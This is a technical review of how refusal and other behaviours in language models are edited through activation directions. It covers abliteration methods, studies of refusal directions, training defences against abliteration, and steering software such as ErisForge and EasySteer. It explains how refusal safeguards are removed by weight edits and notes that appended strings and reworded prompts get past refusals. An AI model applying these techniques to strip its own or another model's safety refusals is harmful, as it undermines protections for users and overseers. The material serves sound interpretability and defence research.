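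Restoring the original row lengths means the edit no longer removes the whole component along r. The example output becomes (−0.4, 0.4, 0), whose component along r is 0.08. This is small next to the original 2.2, but it isn't zero because stretching rows by different factors disturbs the projection in the same way as an uneven gain. Restoring the rows also doesn't guarantee that typical outputs keep their length, since this depends on which inner vectors the model produces.

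**Projection against the baseline mean** changes the direction r before the edit. The baseline mean is the average activation on prompts without the behaviour, such as the casual mean (2, 2, 1). If r has a component along this mean, ablation changes even an average casual activation. Subtracting that component from r and rescaling gives a direction perpendicular to the casual mean, so ablation leaves the mean unchanged. This closely resembles Dang and Ngo's centred ablation and can fail for the same reason. In this example, r and the casual mean point in almost the same direction, and the new direction is about (−0.06, 0.50, −0.87). Its largest entry is the third, which doesn't distinguish formal from casual prompts.

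*Projected Abliteration* (2025), a community blog article, proposes this step for refusal. It reports that the refusal direction in Gemma 3 12B had a negative cosine similarity with the mean activation for harmless requests, and argues that removing the component along that mean from the model could only disturb behaviour that training had already got right. Its test was informal, covered only that model, and included no controlled comparison with the unprojected direction. The article also changed how it averaged the activations, so the successful test is weak evidence for the projection by itself.

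The developer of another tool replied in the comments that an equivalent change had led to slightly worse scores in his own automated search, though he did not consider this a refutation. He also questioned the reasoning, because a model is trained on refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, which gives it no obvious reason to represent "refusing" and "not complying" separately. This is a fair objection to the proposed mechanism, but the step could still protect ordinary activations for purely geometric reasons, which would be the better argument for it.

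Young (2026) calls the evidence for both refinements thin and notes that most of their documentation is in blog posts. Young's own study compares an edit that combines projection and norm preservation with one that uses neither, so it can't separate their effects. An automated search also chose the strengths separately for each method, and it ran only once for each of the main models. On two smaller models, repeating the search with a different random seed changed the measured refusal rate by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Both refinements make sense in principle, but a convincing test would change one at a time, at a fixed strength, on several models and with behaviours other than refusal.

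### Merged weights or a separate adapter

Tools can save a weight edit as a merged model or as an adapter. A merged model contains the edited matrices in place of the originals. An adapter is a small separate file that stores only the change, which a program adds to the original weights when it loads or runs the model.

Adapters suit direction-based edits because the plain edit subtracts r(rᵀW) from W, and r(rᵀW) is one column multiplied by one row, so the edit has rank one. In the example, the column is r and the row is (0.6, 0.8). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the column and row together contain 8,192 numbers, while the full matrix contains 16.8 million. LoRA, the common adapter format, multiplies two thin matrices, so it also allows higher ranks. Young's 2026 study used ranks of one to six for direction-based edits and 50 for a method that fits each matrix by optimisation. Its merged models,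 by contrast, were about as large as the originals, which took up 9 to 66 GB.

Norm preservation does not fit this format exactly, because stretching each row by its own factor changes W in a way that one column and one row cannot fully represent. Even in the small example, the change has rank two. Young used a rank-three approximation for single directions, so the saved models only approximately preserved the original row lengths.

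Reversing an adapter is easy, because removing it leaves the original weights. Young's searches relied on this. The program reset the adapter to zero before each trial and never changed the weights underneath. A merged full-strength edit can't be undone from the merged file alone, even by someone who knows r, because rebuilding W would also require the row rᵀW, which the projection has erased. At partial strength, one could calculate the original matrix from r and s, but keeping the original file is simpler and avoids the small errors that rounding in the stored numbers would leave.

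Quantisation, which rounds weights so that they take up fewer bits, can restore some of the removed component in a merged model. For example, rounding the edited column (0.64, −0.48, 1) to the nearest quarter gives (0.75, −0.5, 1), which has a component of 0.05 along r. An adapter can stay at higher precision while the model underneath is quantised, but a row rᵀW calculated from the unrounded weights no longer quite matches the rounded ones, so a small part of the component remains. In either case, it makes sense to test the quantised version that people will run.

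Estimating the direction seems to be less sensitive to rounding. *Projected Abliteration* measured directions on a 4-bit copy of Gemma 3 12B and applied them to the 16-bit weights, and the edited model still wrote coherent text. The article also compared measurements at both precisions on Nemo Instruct 12B and found only mild differences. Averaging over many prompts probably cancels much of the rounding error. Young's 2025 comparison includes a tool that processes models in 4-bit pieces to save memory.

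An adapter keeps the edit visible, which helps with provenance, the record of where a model came from and what changed in it. But the adapter must be used with the exact version of the original model it was made for, because the row rᵀW depends on those weights. If a program fails to load the adapter, it will run the unedited model, possibly without warning. A merged model runs without extra code, but its file doesn't show which matrices were changed. Anyone who has the original can find out by subtracting its weights from the merged ones, and for a plain rank-one edit the difference also reveals the direction.

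Young's 2026 study recorded the exact revision of every original model. For one model, he used a copy from another publisher and confirmed that its weight files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Merging can still introduce changes unrelated to the edit. The merged versions of Qwen3.5 4B lacked 15 of the original's weight arrays and stored another 48 at lower precision, and Young notes that this alone altered the model's token probabilities. One can separate such effects from those of the edit by exporting the unedited model in the same way and using it as the baseline.

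## What refusal experiments show about single directions

Researchers have used these edits to study refusal more than any other behaviour. Chat models learn in training to decline harmful requests, usually in stock phrases that a program can count. Refusal is therefore convenient for testing whether a model represents a behaviour along one direction alone if removing that direction switches the behaviour off.

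### Removal and addition in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four public test collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each model, they selected one difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless instructions.

To test whether a model needs this direction to refuse, the researchers ablated it at every layer and token while the model answered 100 other harmful instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of these, and ablation sharply reduced the refusals. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a judge model labelled the answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used both methods because an answer without a stock phrase may still be useless or harmless.

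"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, by adding the full difference in means at one layer while models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models then refused many requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

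Another experiment measured activations along the refusal direction without editing them. Some strings of characters make a model comply when a user appends them to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally write most strongly along the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This suggests that the direction also matters in unedited runs, but the evidence comes from one small model and one string.

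Arditi and colleagues also measured side effects of the weight edit. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, ARC covers science, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
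| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to requests that a model refuses. They used several measures of answer quality because they consider each one flawed in some way.

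### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

The claim in the paper's title is that each of the 13 models has at least one vector r that controls refusal in both directions. Ablating r everywhere makes the model answer many harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding r at one layer makes it refuse harmless ones. Affine ablation still relies on a single direction in this sense.

Even if the claim is true, r may not be the only such vector, and the model may represent some information about harm or refusal in other directions. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what r does, and acknowledge that r might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. They call their work an existence proof and say that their method of finding the direction is probably not the best.

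"Necessary" also has a narrow meaning here. Suppose a model refuses only if one part of the network signals that a request is harmful and another part then signals refusal. Removing either signal would stop the refusal, so both would pass the test for necessity.

The result also depends on the system prompt. On a separate set of 159 requests, Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models with and without their default system prompts. The system prompt changed the share of requests answered by 54 to 59 percentage points in the three Llama 2 models, but by less than 10 in the three Qwen models. The wording of the prompts did not fully explain this difference between the model families. The Llama 2 models, at least, can still refuse some requests without the direction.

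### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searches for refusal directions by gradient descent. It adjusts a random vector until removing it suppresses refusals of harmful requests and adding it produces refusals of harmless ones. The objective also penalises changes that the removal makes to answers to harmless requests, measured by KL divergence.

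They then searched for regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular basis vectors with no negative weights. If the basis vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone includes the formality direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). The search optimises the basis vectors together with random samples from the cone, so that every direction inside it should control refusal.

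Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they examined. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams are wider (5,120 entries in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B one).

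A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the refusal vector that Arditi and colleagues found is not unique. But the directions in a cone might all act through the same mechanism. Even perpendicular vectors can affect each other, because the model's layers are non-linear. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

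They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. A search that penalised violations of this condition still found several directions that affected refusal much more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusal further, with diminishing returns. Combining differences in means from several layers did not reduce refusal further.

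This is the best evidence here for more than one mechanism, but Wollschläger and colleagues note that they trained all the directions on the same target answers, which may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. They generated those answers using the difference in means.

The results also suggest that some of the loss on TruthfulQA comes from how researchers estimate the direction, rather than from removing refusal itself. Across seven models, removing a trained direction lowered the score by about 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the trained direction and to 52.8 with the difference in means.

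### Several directions that nearly agree

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for directions that lie close together instead of perpendicular ones. Their premise is that refusal may occupy a curved region of activation space, which a single average describes poorly. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points called neurons that spread out over a set of data. For each example x, the nearest neuron w moves part of the way towards it, and its neighbours on the grid move less:

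w' = w + α(x − w)

A map with one neuron computes the average. Suppose the neuron starts at zero, and α is 1 for the first example and ½ for the second. The first formal activation, (4, 7, 1), moves the neuron to (4, 7, 1), and the second, (6, 5, 1), moves it to (5, 6, 1), which is the formal mean. Subtracting the casual mean gives the ordinary difference in means, so the new method includes the old one as a special case.

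Piras and colleagues obtained 16 candidate directions by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from each of 16 neurons. An automated search then selected two to seven of them to remove. In all eight models tested, removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one, by about 6 to 73 percentage points.

However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage. The new method's search ran for up to 512 trials and optimised the same measure used in the final test, which was compliance with harmful requests as scored by a judge model. The single direction had no comparable search. Piras and colleagues also reported the best of six versions for each model, and their main results do not measure damage to other answers. In Llama 2 7B, their single direction had no effect. Arditi and colleagues had reported a success rate of 22.6% for this model, but Piras and colleagues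 say they could not reproduce it.

It's also unclear what the extra directions represent. Suppose two neurons settle at the formal activations (4, 7, 1) and (6, 5, 1). Subtracting the casual mean (2, 2, 1) gives the directions (2, 5, 0) and (4, 3, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.85. They are similar mainly because both contain the shift from casual to formal, and they differ only in what distinguishes one formal prompt from another. Removing both would delete that distinction as well as the formality.

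The measurements in Llama 2 7B look similar. Removing seven directions reduced the distance between the means for harmful and harmless requests from 8.82 to 2.18, but the average distance between harmful requests and their own mean also fell, from 5.85 to 1.25. Piras and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the procedure removed dimensions that encode variation among harmful requests. Some of that variation could be about topic rather than refusal.

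### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, in order to separate harmfulness from refusal. They recorded activations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template.

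Researchers examined activations for two kinds of exception, harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At each token, they compared these activations with two averages, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. At the end of the request, most of the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and most of the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, so the activations grouped by whether the model had refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

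Zhao and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

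Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them as "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

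This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse, since a vector that only favours negative openings would behave in much the same way. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with this narrower interpretation. So is Dang and Ngo's finding that ablation after the last layer mainly controls the opening of an answer.

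A model can also retain information about harm after it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of these requests still fell in the harmful group. A monitor could use this signal. In Qwen2 7B, a classifier based on it recognised 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had got past the model's refusals, against 17.8% for the safety model Llama Guard 3. On adversarial prompt templates, the classifier recognised 53.5%, against 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. These tests used fine-tuning and altered prompts, so they don't show how well the signal survives directional ablation.

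### Eleven directions with a similar trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes many refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Its 11 prompt sets cover hate speech and crime, but also incomplete requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions from these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions formed one group, and the directions for missing information or ability formed another.

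The researchers then added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The unedited model refused exactly half of each kind. Adding nearly every direction raised the refusal rate on both kinds, often to more than 90%. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, which makes refusal more or less likely overall but can't target only the requests that should be refused.

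The wording did vary. Directions derived from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, while those derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

The similarity is less striking than it appears from the figures, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker strengths and found the same general pattern, though most of the directions unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually. One exception was in Qwen 7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, so it had practically no net effect.

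Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain the common pattern. In each prompt set, Joad and colleagues identified the features that were active more often when the model refused. A small core of features recurred across the sets, while many others were specific to one style or subject. Directions built from ten of these features per set reproduced the same trade-off, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. Two directions can therefore differ substantially and still act on the same core features.

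Removal gave less uniform results. In a test with prompts from all 11 sets, removing directions from individual sets mostly had little effect. Removing one direction estimated from a mixture of the sets stopped 70–87% of the original refusals, depending on the model. According to the paper, removing its general safety direction caused refusals on safety prompts to collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the combined test, where removing that direction stopped fewer than 15% of refusals in every model. The result for the mixed direction is clearer, and suggests that a single vector can cover many kinds of refusal if the prompts used to estimate it are varied enough.

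### Three counts that need not match

These studies seem to disagree about the number of refusal directions partly because they count different things. A study can measure how many directions carry information about refusal, how many can control it, or how many an edit must remove to stop it.

The formality example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a later layer makes the model's answer formal whenever the component along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) exceeds 5. This component is 2.8 for the casual mean (2, 2, 1) and 7.8 for the formal mean (5, 6, 1).

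- **Carrying information.** The first entry alone separates the formal activations from the casual ones, and so does the second. A probe would find the behaviour along (1, 0, 0), along (0, 1, 0) and along many directions between them.
- **Controlling the behaviour.** Adding five units of (1, 0, 0) to the casual mean raises its component along r to 5.8, and adding five units of (0, 1, 0) raises it to 6.8. Both make the answer formal. Removing either direction from the formal mean lowers the component to 4.8 or 3, which makes the answer casual again.
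- **Having to be removed.** Removing r is enough by itself, because it always sets the component to zero.

In the example, two perpendicular directions therefore pass the tests of Arditi and colleagues, as does every direction in the cone between them, although the later layer reads only the component along r. A single mechanism could thus produce both a refusal cone and a larger effect from removing more directions. Removing both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reduces the component along r to zero, which removing either one alone does not.

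Representational independence is harder to reconcile with a single refusal direction. If removing a direction reduces refusal but leaves the component along the difference in means unchanged, later layers must use something that the difference in means misses. That might be a separate mechanism, or the difference in means may be an inaccurate estimate of the one direction that matters. A real model also has many layers that read the residual stream in different ways, so there may be no single direction r.

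The number of directions that must be removed depends on how many refusals may remain and how much other damage is acceptable. Young, reviewing this literature, concludes that an edit does not necessarily have to remove several directions just because the representation is multi-dimensional. He cites work that found safety refusals could be steered along one dimension, and a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it. For most purposes, it seems reasonable to assume that one well-estimated direction can strongly influence refusal but does not fully explain it.

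### Training refusal to survive the edit

Developers can train a model so that removing a direction has less effect. Practitioners call removing refusal by editing weights "abliteration". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that it works because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction.

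They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three models on these extended refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated a new refusal direction and orthogonalised that model's weights against the direction. The table shows scores before and after this edit, in per cent.

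| Model | Refusal rate, ordinary refusals | Refusal rate, extended refusals | MMLU, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The edit reduced refusal by less than 10 percentage points in the retrained models, compared with nearly 80 in the originals. After the edit, a judge model rated between 89.1% and 98.7% of the retrained models' answers as coherent, compared with all of the originals' answers. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that the longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions, some of which the model also uses for other things.

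The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts provides further evidence. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the edit reduced this distance by 37.8% in the original model but by only 13.4% in the retrained one. The other models showed the same tendency, but distance can't be the whole explanation. After the edit, the two averages in Llama 2 7B were 83.3 apart in the original model and only 61.0 apart in the retrained one, yet the retrained model refused far more often.

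The estimated direction may also capture the model's choice of opening instead of the refusal. The estimate comes from tokens before the answer begins, when a retrained model is about to write a neutral overview and the refusal is still several sentences away. The judge model also sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an answer that gave the overview and never refused could have counted as a refusal. Either possibility would weaken the claim that refusal now occupies more dimensions, though neither would make the defence useless.

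Adversarial training is a more direct defence. It removes the refusal direction while the model learns and rewards refusals that occur anyway, so the model has to refuse using features that the removal leaves intact. Young's review reports that one such method reduced the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. It also reports that another method, which ablates the direction at random during training, taught models to rebuild the refusal and cut the success rate by about 95%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests a version that recomputes the direction at every layer during training and simulates the most damaging edit. The success rate fell from 93% to 49% in a model with no other defence.

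These methods don't necessarily increase the number of refusal directions. Young cites a study of a 7B model in which adversarial safety training moved the refusal representation to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. Other defences he reviews add decoy directions to distort the estimate of the refusal direction, which could protect a model even if its refusal still depended on a single direction. A high refusal rate after an edit therefore shows that the edit failed, but not why.

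The percentages are also hard to compare because they come from different models, prompts, scorers and types of edit. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence, found that previous studies had tested each defence against at most one abliteration method. It did not test fine-tuning on harmful examples, and warns that a defence that passes its tests may not withstand such fine-tuning. Young adds that small changes to the test can reverse a claim that a defence is durable. Newer models could become harder to edit if developers adopted these defences, but Young's comparison of older and newer releases found no uniform trend.

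## How software changes a decoder layer

A program that edits activations has to intervene between two decoder layers while the model runs. Suppose layer 10 produces the activation (4, 3, 2) for one token, and the user wants to ablate the formality direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) there. Layer 11 should then receive (1.12, −0.84, 2). Every tool does the same arithmetic, but tools insert it into the run in different ways, which affects what the user has to specify, how the edit is removed and what can go wrong.

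A layer can handle many vectors at once. Its output is an array with three dimensions: the texts in the batch, the tokens in each text, and the entries of each vector. The first pass through the model covers the whole prompt. The model caches intermediate results from attention for reuse, so each later pass handles only the newest token. For a 20-token prompt and a 50-token answer, layer 10 runs 50 times, first on 20 vectors and then on one vector at a time.

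### Hooks on an existing model

PyTorch, the programming library behind most open models, lets a program attach a function, called a forward hook, to any part of a model. Whenever that part finishes its computation, PyTorch calls the hook and gives it the part's output. If the hook returns a new value, PyTorch passes that on instead. In the example, layer 10 computes (4, 3, 2), the hook returns (1.12, −0.84, 2), and layer 11 receives the edited vector. The model's own code does not change. Attaching a hook produces a handle, which the program can later use to remove the hook.

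*SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for simulating and studying conversations that uses hooks. The user names a layer, such as `model.layers.15`, and an Inspector object attaches a hook there and records the activations for every token of every turn. In the code, subtracting a vector from the Inspector ablates that direction, and adding a vector to the Inspector adds it to the activations. In the paper's formulas, ablation first scales the vector to length 1, while addition uses it unscaled. With the difference in means (3, 4, 0), ablation would therefore work correctly, and addition would add a vector of length 5. To get a weaker effect, the user has to shrink the vector first or write a custom steering function.

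Hooks add very little arithmetic. With 4,096 entries per vector, ablation needs about 8,200 multiplications per token, while multiplying by a single square weight matrix needs 16.8 million. The main drawback is that a hook depends on the layer names and output format of one particular model. Code that calls a module's `forward` function directly, rather than calling the module itself, also bypasses the hooks without warning, according to the documentation of OFASys, a PyTorch library for models of text, images and other data.

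### Layer wrappers

A layer wrapper takes the original layer's place in the model's list of layers. The model calls the wrapper, which calls the original layer and edits the output before returning it. This pseudocode does so for formal tone:

```
class EditedLayer:
    create(original, direction, edit, strength):
        store original, edit and strength
        r = direction / length(direction)

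    run(inputs):
        output = original(inputs)
        h = the residual stream in output
        if edit is "ablate":  h = h - strength * dot(h, r) * r
        if edit is "add":     h = h + strength * r
        return output with h in its old place

direction = mean(formal activations) - mean(casual activations)
saved = layers[10]
layers[10] = EditedLayer(saved, direction, "add", strength)
answer = generate("Describe the weather in spring.")
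layers[10] = saved
```

The code computes a separate dot product for each token, and its last line undoes the edit. A wrapper needs no more computation than a hook, but it has to provide everything the surrounding code uses from the original layer. In some models, for instance, that code reads each layer's attention type from a setting on the layer, and the run stops if the wrapper lacks that setting.

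Wrappers also make saving awkward. Wrapping layer 10 changes the names of its weights, because they now belong to a layer inside another layer. A standard loader doesn't find the old names, so tools that use wrappers need a separate way to store an edited model.

### One interface for many architectures

Hooks and wrappers both depend on where a model keeps its layers, which varies between models. In the Hugging Face library, GPT-2 has them in a list called `transformer.h` and Llama in one called `model.layers`. TransformerLens uses the same names for every model. According to its *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `blocks.10.hook_in` is the residual stream that enters layer 10 and `blocks.10.hook_out` is the stream that leaves it. The user passes one of these names and an editing function to `run_with_hooks`, which attaches the function for a single run and then removes it. An abliteration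 tool by the developer FailSpy uses TransformerLens hooks to record activations and calculate directions, as Young describes in his 2025 comparison.

Before version 3.0, released in April 2026, TransformerLens rebuilt every model in its own code. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that each new architecture took considerable work, and that any departure from the original implementation could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 keeps the Hugging Face implementation and wraps it in an adapter that maps the model's parts to common names. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. Each architecture still needs its own adapter. At release, the developers had not yet settled how to split a model across several devices or load quantised weights.

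The new version also changes what users measure. The old loader altered the weights by default. One alteration centred each vector written to the stream by subtracting the average of its entries from every entry. The example activation (4, 3, 2) would become (1, 0, −1), and its component along r would fall from 4.8 to 0.6. Predictions stay the same in models with LayerNorm, which subtracts this average anyway. The new loader leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old processing. TransformerLens' migration guide presents this as the biggest change in behaviour. A direction estimated with one loader may therefore be wrong for the other, even though both versions of the model produce the same text.

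The documentation lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once for the residual stream after attention and once for attention's own output. Ablating a direction only from attention's output would leave the direction's component that was already in the stream. A user can check which vector the name refers to by recording it and adding the MLP's output. In a model that normalises only the inputs of its blocks, the sum equals the layer's final output if the recorded vector was the stream.

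### Interventions as data or as a graph

In the designs so far, someone writes the edit as code for a particular experiment. With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user instead describes an intervention in a configuration, which is data that a program can store, inspect and share. For the running example, the configuration would name layer 10, the layer's output, the tokens to change and the type of operation. The library reads the configuration and applies the intervention to the model. The operation can be fixed, like ablation with a known r, or contain numbers that the library learns by training. Running the original model without the configuration gives the original behaviour.

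A configuration makes it easy to see what an experiment changed, and two people who use the same one are more likely to run the same edit. However, it can only specify operations that the library supports. An unusual operation needs its own code, and the configuration alone no longer fully describes the edit.

nnsight, the library behind *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), turns the user's code itself into a description. The user writes lines that read the output of layer 10, subtract the projection and assign the result back. nnsight doesn't carry these lines out immediately. It records them as a graph, in which each operation is a point and the lines between points show which result feeds into which operation. When the model reaches layer 10, the program carries out the operations that depend on that layer's output, and the run continues from the edited vector. The edit applies only to the run for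 which the user wrote it.

Because the graph is separate from the model, the user can also send the graph to another computer. Outsiders usually can't reach the internals of a hosted model, but the NDIF service hosts large open models and runs such graphs on them, so someone without the necessary hardware can still edit activations. Errors are harder to trace with a graph, because a faulty line may fail only when the graph runs, possibly on a remote machine.

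### Edits inside a serving engine

A model that answers many users at once usually runs in a serving engine, which schedules requests to keep the hardware busy. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds activation edits to vLLM, a widely used engine. While vLLM loads a model, EasySteer compares the class names of the model's parts with a list of known decoder layers and wraps each layer it finds. The wrapper runs the layer, locates the residual stream in its output, applies the edit and returns the output in its original format.

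EasySteer users write a steering request that specifies the vector, the layers and the conditions under which the edit applies. They can limit the edit to particular tokens, positions or stages of the run, such as reading the prompt or writing the answer. If several vectors apply to the same token, users can have EasySteer add them together or give one priority. In mixture-of-experts models, EasySteer can also change the scores that select the experts.

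Xu and colleagues measured how much the edit slowed a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used vectors that contained only zeros, so the answers had the same length with and without the edit. The table shows the percentage loss of speed, calculated from their figures for tokens per second.

| Edit | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
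|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 11 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| One vector, all layers | 21 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 34 | 23 | 19 | 9 |

The losses are far larger than the multiplications alone would cause, probably because the hardware also spends time starting each small operation. A larger model would presumably lose a smaller share because its own layers take longer.

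EasySteer produced long answers in batches 10.8 times as fast as the steering library pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, another steering library. For a single request with a long answer, it was only 2.0 and 1.6 times as fast. Most of the lead in batches seems to come from vLLM rather than from how EasySteer applies its edits. The other two libraries use Hugging Face's ordinary generation code, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure that code's speed without steering.

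| Design | What the user specifies | How to undo the edit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | A layer's name and an editing function | Remove the hook | The code depends on one model's names and formats |
| Layer wrapper | A direction, an operation and the layers to wrap | Put the original layers back | The wrapper must imitate the layer, and saving needs extra code |
| Common interface | A standard name and an editing function | Nothing, after a single run | Every architecture needs an adapter |
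| Data or graph | A configuration, or operations on named outputs | Run the model without them | Errors are harder to trace |
| Serving engine | A request with vectors, layers and conditions | Leave the edit out of the next request | The edit depends on one engine and its versions |

For a first experiment on one model, a hook is probably the best choice because the whole edit fits in a few lines of code that are easy to check. The other designs are worth using when the same edit has to work in several models, be shared with other people or handle many requests.

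### ErisForge in detail

ErisForge is a Python library built around two wrappers for decoder layers. `AblationDecoderLayer` removes a direction from the activations and `AdditionDecoderLayer` adds one. Villosio, the library's developer, presents it in his blog post *ErisForge* as a way to change tone and personality as well as refusal. One of his examples is a model that answers a question about the Moon with a sigh and three short, bored sentences.

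A user who wanted to change formal tone would go through these steps, adapted from the post:

1. Supply two sets of instructions, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite.
2. Have ErisForge convert them to tokens, run the model on both sets and record the outputs.
3. Choose a layer and calculate the direction from the difference between the two sets of outputs at that layer. Villosio starts near the middle of the model and advises users to test other layers.
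4. Optionally, let the library search a range of layers and compare the results with a scorer, a function that rates the model's answers.
5. Run the model with the direction and read the answers.
6. Save the edited model.

The library's built-in scorer, `ExpressionRefusalScorer`, checks for common refusal phrases. It can't rate formality, so a search for a formal-tone direction needs a different scorer, such as one that uses a judge model to rate formality.

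Villosio warns that the search may also run out of memory. His example catches any error, prints a message and continues, with the direction variable still containing the vector from step 3. Someone who misses the message will believe they are using the best direction from the search.

The code repository's README, Tsadoq, in *ErisForge*, gives a shorter example with GPT-2. (Tsadoq is Villosio's account name.) It skips the estimation and uses `torch.rand(768)`, a vector of 768 random numbers between 0 and 1, where a learned direction would go. This placeholder shows only how to call the functions. It doesn't represent any behaviour, and three of its properties could mislead someone who keeps it:

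- Its length is about 16, not 1. If the wrapper didn't rescale it, full ablation would subtract about 256 times the correct amount.
- All its entries are positive, so any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A set of them would therefore be a poor random control, because the vectors would all point in much the same direction.
- The README calls `torch.rand` once for running the model and again for saving it, which produces two different vectors.

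The two calls also take different arguments. `run_forged_model` takes the wrapper class, the direction, the first and last layer of the range, and the instructions to answer. It returns conversations, although the README stores them in a variable called `ablated_model`. The example range is 2 to 4, which could mean two layers or three. `save_model` takes the direction and a scale factor, but no wrapper class or range. Its documented arguments therefore don't show how to save an addition instead of an ablation, or how to limit the saved edit to the layers used in the test.

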